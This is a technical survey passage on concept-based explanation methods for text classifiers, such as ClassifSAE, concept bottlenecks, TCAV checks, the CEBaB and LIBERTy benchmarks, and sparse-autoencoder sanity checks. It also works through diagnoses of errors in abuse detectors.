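ClassifSAE, a method by Le Bail and colleagues, adapts the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which is usually trained without regard to the label. The method adds a linear classifier that receives only some of the SAE's features and learns to reproduce the target model's predictions, including the wrong ones. This training pushes information relevant to the label into those features, which are the only ones the method keeps as concepts.

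In the main experiments, the SAE has ten active features per text. A training penalty discourages any feature from being active in more than 10% of the texts. Without it, some features were active in a large share of the texts and overlapped heavily, which made them less useful for telling texts apart.

The researchers measure a concept's impact only on texts in which it is active. If removing a concept changes 20% of the labels in those texts, but the concept is active in just 5% of the dataset, its average effect on the whole dataset is only 1%. The conditional figure is more useful for studying errors, which may depend on rare concepts. The results for a BERT detector of offensive tweets were:

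| Method | Recovery accuracy | Labels changed when removing an active concept | Average share of tweets with the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP | 97.0% | 0.1% | 45% |
| HI-Concept | 99.5% | 1.7% | 39% |
| Ordinary SAE | 98.1% | 0.7% | 13% |
| ClassifSAE | 97.8% | 10.3% | 9% |

ClassifSAE also had more impact than HI-Concept with four of the other six classifiers of offensive tweets. But with BERT, HI-Concept had about three times as much impact as ClassifSAE on average across all four datasets. The best method for news topics or film reviews may therefore not be the best for abuse.

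Le Bail and colleagues judge how easy a concept is to interpret by comparing the texts in which it is active. They measure the similarity between each pair with an embedding model, and a higher average suggests a clearer theme. For BERT and offensive tweets, the average was 0.25 with ClassifSAE and 0.21 with both HI-Concept and independent component analysis, a much older method whose scores were close to those of randomly paired texts. By this measure, the themes that ClassifSAE found in these tweets were only slightly more coherent than chance, though texts that share a tone but not a topic might also score low.

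ClassifSAE traced the error in the basketball report in two stages. It first identified three active concepts in the text, two associated with sports and one with world news. It then applied Integrated Gradients to each concept's activation instead of the final prediction, which showed that the agency tag had strongly activated the world-news concept. Deleting the tag and running the classifier again would show whether the tag was enough to cause the error.

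### Concept bottlenecks

Discovery methods have to approximate how a classifier uses its representations. A concept bottleneck makes part of this process visible. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) proposed a design in which one part of the network predicts a score for each concept and another predicts the label from those scores alone. If the second part is linear, the logit is a weighted sum of the scores plus a constant.

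Suppose a toxicity detector flags the comment "Please stop calling her an idiot". It uses three concepts, and the constant is −2:

| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.9 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Threat | 0.05 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Condemnation of abuse | 0.1 | −3 | −0.3 |

The logit is 1.55, which gives a probability of 0.82. But the comment clearly condemns abuse, so its score for that concept should be close to 1. Correcting the score lowers the logit to −1.15 and the probability to 0.24. The detector's mistake therefore came from a wrong concept score, and more training examples of people condemning abuse might help.

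The same false positive could also come from a wrong weight. If the score for condemnation were already 1 but its weight were only −0.5, the probability would be 0.79. The detector would have identified the objection but given it too little weight. Changing the weight would affect every comment that condemns abuse, so the developers would need to check other predictions. If the detector had no concept for condemnation, they could make neither correction.

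Koh and colleagues' design needs training texts with labels for every concept. Text versions use language models to reduce this labeling work. In Text Bottleneck Models, by Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2024), a language model generates concepts over several rounds and assigns each text a value for each concept. A linear layer then predicts the text's label from these values. CB-LLM, by Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025), uses a language model to generate concepts typical of each class. An embedding model measures how well each training text matches each concept, and the classifier learns to predict these scores before it predicts the class.

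These methods save labelling, but a language model can miss a concept, as an analyst can. For "world news", it will probably suggest diplomacy and war before a news agency's tag. The bottleneck may also reduce accuracy, although the loss can be small. On news topics, *Gated Concept Adapters* reports 94.5% accuracy for CB-LLM and 94.8% for an ordinary RoBERTa classifier.

### When concept scores contain hidden information

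A concept bottleneck can give a misleading explanation if its concept scores contain information that the concepts' names do not suggest. Researchers call this leakage. It can happen when training rewards accurate labels as well as accurate concept scores, because small differences in a score can help predict the label.

Suppose a detector has only one concept, "insult", and its logit is 20 times the insult score minus 4. Neither of these comments contains an insult, but the detector has learned to give the threat a slightly higher score:

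| Comment | Insult score | Logit | Probability of "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "See you at the meeting" | 0.1 | −2 | 0.12 |
| "I know where you live" | 0.3 | 2 | 0.88 |

The detector labels both comments correctly, but an analyst would conclude that it had flagged the threat as an insult. The insult score carries information about threats, so correcting it to 0 would lower the probability for the threat to 0.02 and create an error.

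One way to test for leakage is to round every concept score to 0 or 1 and measure the accuracy again. In this example, both scores would become 0 and the detector would miss the threat. A fall in accuracy doesn't prove leakage, because rounding also removes real differences between mild and severe insults. Another test is to replace the scores with human concept labels. If this corrects the concepts but makes the predictions worse, the original scores probably contained other information that the final layer used.

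Adding a "threat" concept might help here, but no list of concepts covers everything that makes a comment toxic. The fewer concepts a bottleneck model has, the more it can reduce its training error by encoding extra information in the concept scores.

### Gated Concept Adapters on toxic comments

*Gated Concept Adapters* describes a bottleneck that learns its concepts without concept labels. For toxicity, the researchers attached small networks, known as adapters, to every layer of ModernBERT, a newer model of the same type as BERT. The classifier makes a prediction in four steps:

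1. At each layer, an adapter converts each token's representation into 40 concept values.
2. A gate multiplies each value by a number between 0 and 1, so a concept can count for one token and not for another.
3. A weighted average over the tokens gives 40 concept values for the whole text at that layer.
4. For each label, such as "insult", the classifier takes a weighted average of these values across the layers and calculates the logit with a linear formula.

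A concept's contribution to a label's logit is the concept's value multiplied by the weight of its layer and by the concept's weight for that label. If these are 0.8, 0.5 and 3, the concept adds 1.2 to the logit. Training also penalizes the classifier for using many concepts for each text and for learning duplicate concepts.

Adding the bottleneck to ModernBERT lowered F1-scores slightly on Civil Comments, from 0.716 to 0.708 for overall toxicity and from 0.594 to 0.579 on average over six labels. The drop was larger when the researchers used RoBERTa to recognise 28 emotions, where the average F1-score fell from 0.523 to 0.459. For emotions with fewer than 100 test examples, the score fell by 0.124 on average, so a bottleneck may add errors in rare categories.

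To test whether the toxicity detector uses its concepts, the researchers removed those that contributed most to a prediction. On comments that the detector had correctly flagged as toxic, this lowered the average probability of "toxic" by 0.347. Removing the same number of randomly chosen concepts lowered it by only 0.003.

The comparison with random concepts is less demanding than it looks. ModernBERT's 22 layers give the detector 880 concept values, but only about 22 of them are clearly active in a typical comment. Ten concepts chosen at random would include an active one in only about one in four comments, so most random removals change almost nothing. Removing randomly chosen active concepts would be a fairer comparison.

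A large effect also does not mean that the concepts are understandable. In the emotion experiment, the gap between targeted and random removal was larger without the penalties that encourage clear concepts (0.368) than with them (0.282). But the concepts overlapped more without the penalties, which would make them harder to name.

The names are often unreliable. After training, two language models propose a name for each concept from the phrases and examples that activate it, and a third chooses one. An automated audit of 100 toxicity concepts fully accepted 62 names. One rejected name was "Negative Moral Character / thank", for a concept whose examples included several expressions of thanks. Another mentioned anti-Muslim sentiment, although the texts that most activated the concept mainly contained crude sexual language. An analyst who relied on that name could wrongly attribute an error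 to religious bias.

The researchers give two examples of errors by the toxicity detector:

| | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|
| Comment or excerpt | "What a load of rubbish!" | "Islamic Terrorism was not born" |
| Human labels | Non-toxic | Toxic, identity attack |
| Probability of "toxic" | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Active concepts | Negative or dismissive language | Identity and topic |

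The comment about rubbish is dismissive, so the concept score seems correct. The more likely problem is that the detector gives dismissive language too much weight, even when it isn't aimed at a person. Removing the dismissive concepts from this comment would show whether they account for the high score.

The second error depends partly on the threshold. The detector gave the comment a probability of 0.68 but did not flag it, so the threshold must have been higher. A threshold of 0.5 would have made the prediction correct. However, the score for "identity attack" was only 0.16, so the detector largely missed the attack even though concepts related to identity were active.

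This design also leaves much of the network unexplained. Each ModernBERT layer still passes its full representations to the next, and only the final prediction has to use the concepts. An analyst can see that a dismissive concept was active but needs another method, such as token attribution, to find out why.

A bottleneck also creates a new classifier, which may make different mistakes from the old one. If a platform wants to know why its current detector flagged a comment, an explanation from a retrained bottleneck may not apply. The researchers also tested a version that freezes an already trained network and adds the concept adapters on top. Its F1-score on emotions was 0.509, close to the original classifier's 0.523, but it still replaces the part that makes the final decision.

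### Tests on misclassified texts

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from whole test sets or correct predictions. Researchers have tested them much less on errors:

| Method | Main tests | Evidence from misclassified texts |
|---|---|---|
| LACOAT | Label changes after removing a cluster | Human ratings of 22 explanations, and several examples |
| HI-Concept | Recovery accuracy, impact, and a user study with random texts | An example from news |
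| ClassifSAE | Recovery accuracy, impact, and similarity of texts | An example from news |
| Gated Concept Adapters | F1-score, and removing concepts from correctly flagged comments | Examples from toxicity and emotion data |

CB-LLM's results in *Gated Concept Adapters* also cover only accuracy, concept structure and the effect of removing concepts.

In the LACOAT study, four people rated explanations for 28 correct and 22 wrong predictions. They found that the clusters helped them understand 27 of the correct predictions and 17 of the wrong ones. ChatGPT's summaries helped with 16 of the correct predictions but only one of the wrong ones. For errors, the summaries mostly stated that the text and the cluster had nothing in common. This may be a useful warning that a prediction is wrong, but it doesn't explain why.

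These ratings measure whether people felt that an explanation helped, not whether they understood the error correctly. This difference matters because the students in Johnson and colleagues' image study wrote many plausible but incorrect descriptions of errors.

Yu and colleagues also examined a negative film review that the classifier had labelled positive. Replacing "laughing" with "kidding" corrected the prediction and moved the review to a different cluster, which suggests that the classifier had wrongly treated "laughing stock" as positive. However, the researchers found this replacement by using a program to search for word changes that reverse a prediction. Other changes might have worked too, so this one does not prove that "laughing" caused the error.

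HI-Concept's user study used a more objective measure, in which participants tried to predict a BERT classifier's decisions on 100 randomly chosen news texts. They were right 72.5% of the time without explanations, 80.5% with HI-Concept and 68.5% with ConceptSHAP. But they saw the texts without explanations first, and the classifier probably made few errors. If it was as accurate as Le Bail and colleagues' BERT classifier, which got 93% of news texts right, it misclassified only about seven of the 100. Participants could therefore have improved substantially without getting better at predicting the classifier's errors.

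Some apparent errors in these studies are probably labelling mistakes. In an example from HI-Concept, the dataset labels a report beginning "dream team leads Spain 44-42 at halftime" as world news, but the classifier labelled it as sport. HI-Concept highlighted "dream team" and "game", which are good reasons for a prediction that looks correct. Yu and colleagues also found that many of the wrong predictions they examined had incorrect labels. Discovered concepts can help analysts find such cases and remove them before looking for weaknesses in the classifier.

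*Gated Concept Adapters* includes removal tests on errors, but only as individual examples. In one, the emotion classifier labelled "The thought of shooting anything at asylum seekers is appalling" as disgust, while the dataset's label was fear. Removing the concepts that contributed most to disgust lowered the probability of disgust from 0.44 to 0.06, which supports the idea that they caused the wrong prediction. Removing the concepts that contributed most to fear lowered the probability of fear from 0.10 to 0.03. These concepts had therefore raised the probability of fear, but the test does not show why they raised it so little.

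## Checking that a concept attribution is real

An attribution method gives a score to any group of texts that an analyst names as a concept, even if the texts have nothing in common. A score can also reflect a related concept rather than the named one, or an influence too weak to change any prediction. It makes sense to start with the checks that need only the concept examples, because a score that fails them isn't worth the effort of writing edited texts.

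### Accuracy on new examples

The separator used to compute a CAV, or the concept model used to compute a CG, should recognise the concept in texts outside its training set. If its accuracy on these texts is close to chance, its direction is largely arbitrary and the resulting scores mean very little.

Schnoor and colleagues warn that accuracy can mislead when the groups with and without the concept differ greatly in size, so accuracy is easier to interpret on a test set with groups of equal size.

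Nicolson and colleagues trained separators for a melanoma classifier. Those for clinical features such as irregular streaks were only 50–65% accurate when trained against random images. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when the comparison images were instead ones experts had labelled as lacking the feature. Separators for dark corners, dark borders and rulers, which have nothing to do with the disease, reached 80–90%.

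A text classifier may also appear to respond more to profanity than to sarcasm partly because profanity is easier to recognise and so has a better CAV. The comparison texts also affect what a CAV means. Comparing insults with random comments gives a direction that includes hostility in general, while comparing them with other hostile comments gives a narrower one.

### Repeated runs and random concepts

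The next check is to repeat the analysis with new random texts. Wenkmann and Garreau note that one run might give a direction score of 0.7 and another 0.5, which would support different conclusions about the same concept. If the scores still vary widely with more random texts, many inputs probably have a sensitivity close to zero, so the concept has no clear direction of influence on them.

New random texts can't reveal a poor choice of concept examples, so an analyst should also collect insults from a second source and compare the scores. Wenkmann and Garreau cite earlier work in which CAVs learned for the same concept from different datasets pointed in quite different directions.

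Stable scores can still be meaningless. Suppose an analyst picks 50 comments at random, calls them "concept X" and compares them with 500 sets of other random comments. All 500 CAVs share the same 50 comments, so their direction scores tend to agree. If the scores average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2, a t-test against 0.5 gives a t-value of about 11, which makes "concept X" look highly significant.

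*Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) reports this failure in image classifiers. The t-test that Kim and colleagues proposed had a false positive rate of 100% on the concepts considered, because it underestimated how much meaningless vectors vary. A permutation test reduced the rate to 0%. This test shuffles the labels "concept" and "not concept" among the examples, calculates a new vector and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffled vectors that produce a sensitivity at least as strong as the real vector's.

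Testing many concepts raises the risk of a false positive. Testing five concepts at four layers takes 20 tests. If none of the concepts matters and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes at the 0.05 significance level is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025 here. The smallest p-value that n shuffles can produce is 1/(n + 1), so the analyst needs at least 399 shuffles for any concept to pass. Kim and colleagues corrected for only two hypotheses, which would be far too lenient for 20 tests.

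### Agreement between layers

A concept can pass these checks at two layers and still have opposite effects on the same class. Nicolson and colleagues studied this with Elements, a set of artificial images in which they controlled every shape, colour and texture. Their separators recognised shapes with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, but the concept "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" at one layer and a negative one at the next.

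To measure how common this is, they compared each layer's direction score with the average for random CAVs at that layer:

Consistency = |2 × (share of layers above the random average − 0.5)|

The consistency is 0.5 if three of four layers are above the random average, and 0 if two are above and two below. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a network trained on photographs, while coin flips at four layers would average about 0.38. Most concepts therefore had a fairly consistent direction, but 23% of the Elements scores and 14% of the photograph scores were 0.5 or lower.

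CAVs from different layers normally disagree to some extent, because the non-linear processing between layers generally prevents them from being fully consistent. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that they capture different aspects of a concept.

An analyst who tests only one layer may happen to pick one that supports the explanation they favour. If "insult" raises the "toxic" logit at some layers and lowers it at others, the scores don't justify claiming that insults caused the error.

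### Separating correlated concepts

Concepts that occur together are harder to check because their scores can be stable, significant and consistent across layers. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of the Elements dataset. In the first, every combination of colour and shape was equally common. In the second, only triangles could be red, and in the third, "red" and "triangle" always occurred together. The cosine similarity between the "red" and "triangle" CAVs rose with each version, and in the third they were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

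In the second version, "red" got a high direction score for the class "striped triangles", although colour was not part of the class definition. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues considered it unlikely that the network used colour. Perfect accuracy shows that the network didn't need red, but it could still have used colour as extra evidence without making a mistake, because every red shape in that dataset was a triangle.

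CAVs for mutually exclusive concepts often had negative cosine similarity to each other, so the "red" CAV also represented "not blue" and "not green". In a toxicity detector, an "insult" CAV might also partly represent "not polite".

A high cosine between the "insult" and "obscene" CAVs is a warning, but it doesn't show which concept the detector uses. To find out, an analyst can write comments in which the two concepts occur separately. A detector might give these logits:

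| Comment | Insult | Profanity | "Toxic" logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You damn fool" | Yes | Yes | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| "You fool" | Yes | No | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| "That damn printer broke" | No | Yes | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| "That printer broke" | No | No | −2 | 0.12 |

Profanity adds 3 or 3.5 to the logit, while the insult adds 1 or 1.5. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier makes two errors in the table: it flags a complaint about a printer and misses an insult. Both errors are consistent with too much reliance on profanity. A real test would need many comments of each kind, because the four sentences also differ in other ways.

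### Why a high score may not change the label

Because CAV sensitivity and CG describe infinitesimal changes, they may be a poor guide to what happens when an analyst removes an insult altogether.

Suppose a detector calculates an insult score and a threat score, each between 0 and 1, and its logit depends only on the higher one:

z = 6 × max(insult, threat) − 2

The detector flags a joke between two friends who are playing a game, "Watch your back, you idiot":

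| Comment | Insult | Threat | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Watch your back, you idiot" | 0.9 | 0.85 | 3.4 | 0.97 |
| "Watch your back" | 0 | 0.85 | 3.1 | 0.96 |
| "You idiot" | 0.9 | 0 | 3.4 | 0.97 |
| "Good luck" | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |

Removing the insult from the original comment lowers the logit by only 0.3, because the threat score then keeps the logit high. The rates of change at the original comment don't reveal this. There, the logit rises by 6 per unit of the insult score and by 0 per unit of the threat score, which makes "insult" appear to explain everything. If the rate of 6 held all the way, removing the insult would lower the logit by 5.4 and reverse the decision. Teaching the detector that friends sometimes call each other idiots would therefore not correct this error. The label changes only when both concepts are removed, so analysts should edit suspected concepts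 together as well as separately.

A low gradient can be just as misleading. If the logit were 4 × tanh(3 × insult) − 2, a comment with an insult score of 1 would have a logit of 1.98. The tanh curve is almost flat there, so the gradient is only about 0.12. But lowering the score to 0 would reduce the logit to −2 and the probability from 0.88 to 0.12.

Gradients on probabilities also suffer from saturation, meaning that the factor p(1 − p) shrinks them when the detector is confident. In the joke, the gradient of 6 on the logit becomes 0.19 on the probability. As a result, this method can show no sensitivity to any concept for confident errors, which are often the errors an analyst most wants to explain.

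Logits avoid this problem, but a change in a logit doesn't show whether the decision changed. If an edit lowered the logit from 3.4 to 0.4, the comment would stay flagged at a probability threshold of 0.5 despite the large effect. It helps to report both the change in the logit and the new label.

### Removing a concept, with a fair control

Ablation makes a larger change by removing a concept from the representation. Removing anything may disturb the prediction, so the result needs to be compared with the effect of removing something else. Removing randomly chosen concepts is a weak comparison when most of them are inactive, as the test of Gated Concept Adapters showed.

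Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used a better control. They removed SAE features from two language models and measured the change in the logit of the word that each feature seemed to promote. As a control for each feature, they removed another feature from the same layer that was active at the same position and had a vector of similar length. The chosen feature had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. The median logit change was 0.8–7.1 for the chosen features and 0.02–0.13 for the controls.

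Liu and Deng picked controls that had no clear link to any group of words. This suits their purpose of confirming that the chosen features promote the words their weights suggest. For a toxicity detector, a harder comparison would be another named concept active in the same comment. If removing "negative emotion" lowers the logit as much as removing "insult", the test gives no reason to attribute the prediction to "insult" in particular.

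Ablation can also create a representation that no real text would produce, and how the detector responds to that representation may be a poor guide to how it responds to real comments. Editing the text avoids this problem as long as the edited version still reads naturally.

### CEBaB: measuring a concept's effect with edited reviews

A good edit changes one concept and leaves everything else alone. Such edits are hard to make and even harder to verify, so most studies of explanation methods have had no true effects to compare with. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) provides a benchmark with these effects for restaurant reviews.

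They started with 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable and asked crowdworkers to change how each one described the food, service, ambiance or noise. In one of their simplified examples, changing the food to negative turns "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" into "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". Editing produced a total of 15,089 texts. Five workers labelled each aspect of a text as positive, negative or unknown, and five rated the whole text from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the intended change.

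To find a concept's effect on one decision, Abraham and colleagues run the classifier on both versions and subtract:

Individual effect = output for the edited review − output for the original review

The output is a list of probabilities, one for each star rating, so the effect is a list too. Averaging over many pairs gives the concept's overall effect. Because people also rated the edited reviews, it is possible to compare the classifier's response with theirs. Changing an aspect from negative to positive raised the ratings by these amounts:

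| Aspect | People's ratings | BERT's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two sets of effects well aligned. The concepts rank in the same order in both, but BERT responded about 45% more strongly than people to service and 37% more strongly to ambiance. These averages may not cover exactly the same reviews. A classifier like this could rate a good restaurant too low because of one rude waiter. An attribution score alone can't reveal this error, because there is no human effect to compare it with. Checking a toxicity classifier this way would require people to label both the original and the edited comments.

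### How explanation methods did on CEBaB

The researchers then tested how well six explanation methods, including TCAV and ConceptSHAP, predicted the effects without access to the edited reviews, and compared them with a simple baseline. To estimate the effect of bad food in the lobster review, the baseline finds another real review with bad food, good ambiance, bad service and no mention of noise. It then subtracts the classifier's output for the lobster review from the output for the other review.

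For a BERT classifier that assigns one of five ratings, this baseline was the best method overall at predicting the direction and size of the effects. Iterative nullspace projection, which uses linear classifiers to remove a concept from the representation, predicted direction equally well. TCAV did worse than the baseline on every measure.

The comparison puts TCAV at a disadvantage to the baseline. The baseline is told which change the editor made and uses predicted labels for all four aspects. The study's version of TCAV produces one list of sensitivities per concept and review, so its estimate is the same whether an edit makes the opinion of the food negative or removes any mention of it. TCAV's sensitivities are also rates per unit of distance, while the true effects are differences in probability, so their sizes are not directly comparable. But TCAV also did worse on the measure that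 ignores size, so the difference in units can't fully explain its worse results.

An analyst should therefore not rely on a sensitivity to predict how a detector would respond to a comment if it had no insult. The analyst can instead find a similar comment without an insult, which takes little compute and doesn't require access to the detector's gradients.

### Later work on edits and matching

Writing edits by hand is slow, so Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) had language models write them in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*. On CEBaB, these edits predicted concept effects better than matching, which looks for an otherwise similar existing text with the desired concept value, but matching was up to 1,000 times faster. Averaging over several edits or matches improved every method they tested, so one edited version of a misclassified comment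 is probably not enough. *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (2024) edits the representation instead of the text, and its estimates of average effects on CEBaB were close to those from the human edits.

Gat and colleagues also proposed order-faithfulness as a minimum requirement for explanations. If an explanation ranks "profanity" above "insult", changing the profanity should affect the prediction more than changing the insult. They proved that methods based on approximate edits meet this requirement, while methods that only use correlations in observed data can fail because of a hidden common cause. The proof assumes that the approximate edits give the right prediction on average, which a language model's edits may not do.

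Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, tested this with longer and more complex texts. They wrote equations for how concepts influence one another, such as how a job applicant's gender might affect their education and work experience. GPT-4o then wrote a text from the resulting values. To change a concept, they recalculated everything that depends on it and had GPT-4o write the text again with the same writer profile and outline. The benchmark covers job applications, medical posts and interviews about workplace violence. Averaged over these three datasets and five classifiers, the results were:

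| Method | Error (0 is perfect) | Order-faithfulness (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with a fine-tuned model's representations | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concept labels, as in CEBaB's baseline | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Edits by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |

The language model's edits, which had done best on CEBaB, ranked effects no better than chance, since guessing would give an order-faithfulness of about 0.5. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well on CEBaB because they are good at imitating how people edit short texts.

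The two benchmarks also measure different effects. In *LIBERTy*, changing an applicant's gender can change their work history, while an edit in CEBaB is supposed to change only one aspect. An analyst explaining why a detector flagged a particular comment usually wants the narrower change. The new results are therefore a reason to check a language model's edits, but not to stop using them.

The best matching method selects matches using representations from a fine-tuned encoder. Its error was 0.16 for DeBERTa, which is also a fine-tuned encoder, but 0.48 for GPT-4o. Matching may work better when the model that selects the matches resembles the classifier it helps explain.

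Toker and colleagues also combined ConceptSHAP with TCAV to rank concepts by their overall importance. In each of the two examples they show, the combination found only one of the three most important concepts. Someone using such a list to analyze errors could easily start with the wrong concept.

### Sparse autoencoders against random baselines

SAE features need another check because nobody specifies in advance what they should represent. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial representations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance in these representations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were common ones, so SAEs may miss the concept needed to explain an error when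 that concept is rare.

The researchers then trained SAEs on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. As baselines, they trained other SAEs in which part of the network kept its random starting values or stayed close to them. The baselines nearly matched the ordinary SAEs on three common tests:

| Test | Ordinary SAEs | Random baselines |
|---|---|---|
| How well a description predicts when a feature is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
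| How well single features identify known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How well changing features edits one fact and spares others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The closest matches generally came from a baseline that still learned a good deal, since training could turn each feature's direction up to about 37 degrees from its random start. That is a large change in a space where random directions are almost at right angles. When the directions were completely fixed, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Training clearly matters, but features can have understandable descriptions with little training. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

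Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, defend SAEs as tools for discovery. They respond to earlier studies in which SAEs did worse than simple methods at detecting known concepts and at steering language models towards them. In one such study of 113 classification tasks, classifiers using SAE features did no better than classifiers using the original representations. Peng and colleagues argue that such tasks start with a known concept, while the strength of SAEs is listing concepts that nobody has thought of. They point to successes such as finding which properties of news headlines predict readers' engagement.

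By this reasoning, an analyst who already suspects the concept "insult" should use an ordinary CAV or concept model, and an analyst with no suspect concept could look through SAE features for ideas. The random baselines still matter in the second case because an SAE for Gemma-2-2B has 73,728 features, and some will be active in most of a detector's false positives by chance. Analysts can guard against this by choosing a feature using half of the errors and testing it on the other half, then editing the concept out of some comments.

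Another quick check is to reword a misclassified comment without changing its meaning. If a "threat" feature is no longer active but the detector still makes the same mistake, that feature is a doubtful explanation. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often features stay active under this kind of rewording. They studied TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the highest-scoring features. Raising that number from 32 to 128 in SAEs for GPT-2 improved reconstruction, but the share of rare features that stayed active fell from 64.5% to 49.7%. Features that had scored just high enough to be kept were the most likely to become inactive.

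### Whether explanations help people find errors

An attribution can pass all these checks and still be of little use to the person reading it. Few studies have involved people, and neither the HI-Concept study by Zhao and colleagues nor the LACOAT ratings specifically measured whether explanations help people predict a classifier's errors.

A better test would use equal numbers of correct and incorrect classifier decisions. A participant who ignored the explanations and always gave the correct label would predict only 50% of the decisions correctly. To do better, participants would have to anticipate the classifier's mistakes. Comparing their scores with and without concept explanations would show whether the explanations helped.

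## Two diagnoses of abusive-language classifiers

A concept score can explain a classifier's errors only if an analyst can connect the score to the texts the classifier gets wrong. Nejadgholi and colleagues tried to make this connection for missed abuse in 2022 and for wrongly flagged comments in 2023.

### Why older detectors missed pandemic-era abuse

The 2022 study tested abuse detectors on two sets of tweets about COVID-19. The researchers labeled 85% of the hateful tweets in the COVID-HATE dataset as explicitly abusive, compared with 8% in a sample from the East-Asian Prejudice dataset.

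The researchers trained five RoBERTa classifiers with the same settings on different data. Three learned only from texts written before the pandemic: Wikipedia comments, a smaller Wikipedia set in which all the abuse is explicit, and the Founta tweets. The other two learned from the pandemic tweets. The researchers then calculated direction scores for explicit and implicit anti-Asian abuse. The implicit examples here come from East-Asian Prejudice, and a dash marks tests that would have reused training data:

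| Training data | F1, mostly explicit abuse | F1, mostly implicit abuse | Direction score, explicit | Direction score, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Wikipedia, explicit abuse only | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Founta | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| COVID-HATE | – | 0.62 | – | 0.35 |
| East-Asian Prejudice | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The three older classifiers responded to explicit abuse but not to implicit abuse, and all did much worse on the mostly implicit tweets. Only the classifier trained on East-Asian Prejudice responded significantly to both concepts, and it did best on implicit abuse. Nejadgholi and colleagues conclude that training data needs to include examples of implicit abuse.

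The datasets' vocabularies support this explanation. Among the 100 most frequent words in each dataset's abusive texts, Wikipedia and COVID-HATE share 33, nine of them profane or hostile. Wikipedia and East-Asian Prejudice share only 15, all ordinary words such as "people" and "need". A detector that had learned to rely on profanity would find little of it in the East-Asian Prejudice tweets.

### How much the 2022 scores explain

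The F1-scores exaggerate the difference in performance between explicit and implicit abuse, because F1 depends on how common abuse is. Hateful tweets make up 43% of COVID-HATE but only 19% of East-Asian Prejudice. A program that flagged every tweet would score 0.60 on the first and 0.32 on the second, so the Wikipedia classifier's 0.69 on COVID-HATE is only 0.09 higher than flagging everything.

That classifier found 78% of the hateful tweets in COVID-HATE and 21% of those in East-Asian Prejudice. But its published precision and recall imply that it also flagged about 38% of the non-hateful tweets in COVID-HATE and 8% in East-Asian Prejudice. Some of these may be rude tweets that don't meet the datasets' narrower definition of hate. The classifier therefore found a larger share of the hateful tweets in COVID-HATE partly because it flagged a larger share of all tweets there, hateful or not.

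The area under the ROC curve (AUC) does not depend on class balance. It is the probability that a randomly chosen abusive text scores higher than a randomly chosen non-abusive one. The Wikipedia classifier's AUC was 0.74 on COVID-HATE and 0.64 on East-Asian Prejudice, and the Founta classifier's was 0.73 and 0.69. The older classifiers handled the mostly implicit tweets worse, but by a smaller margin than the F1-scores suggest.

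The classifier trained on COVID-HATE is an exception to the explanation. Its direction score for implicit abuse did not differ significantly from the score for random tweets, yet the classifier found 66% of the hostile tweets in East-Asian Prejudice. A low concept score therefore doesn't always mean that a classifier will miss examples of the concept.

The scores may also add little to what the errors already show, because CAVs made from averages partly reflect how the classifier labels the example tweets. An analyst could run the classifier on the 100 implicit examples and count how many it flags, which would estimate its detection rate to within about ten percentage points. The diagnosis identifies the kind of abuse the classifier misses, but not what in the network causes the misses.

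A stronger test is to make a classifier more sensitive to implicit abuse and see whether it misses less of it. In *KTCR*, Garg, Kavuri and colleagues (2024) did this with a Wikipedia-trained classifier. They used 3,000 implicitly hateful tweets to adjust its representations, without adding those tweets to its ordinary training data. They report that F1 on the East-Asian Prejudice dataset rose from 0.27 to 0.61.

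Much of that increase may come from a change of measure. Garg, Kavuri and colleagues use macro F1, which averages the scores for the abusive and non-abusive classes, while the 0.27 matches the 2022 score for the abusive class alone. The original Wikipedia classifier would have had a macro F1 of about 0.57. The AUC also rose only slightly, from 0.64 in the 2022 study to about 0.68, so the experiment supports the diagnosis only weakly.

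### Measuring false global sufficiency

The 2023 study examines false positives caused by false global sufficiency, in which a classifier treats a concept as enough to determine the label in any context. Nejadgholi and colleagues distinguish this from a spurious correlation, in which the concept is irrelevant to the label.

To measure false sufficiency, they use a challenge set in which every text contains the concept and half the texts are abusive. They calculate the classifier's accuracy at every threshold from 0 to 1, plot it as a curve and subtract the area under the curve from 1:

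False sufficiency = 1 − area under the accuracy–threshold curve

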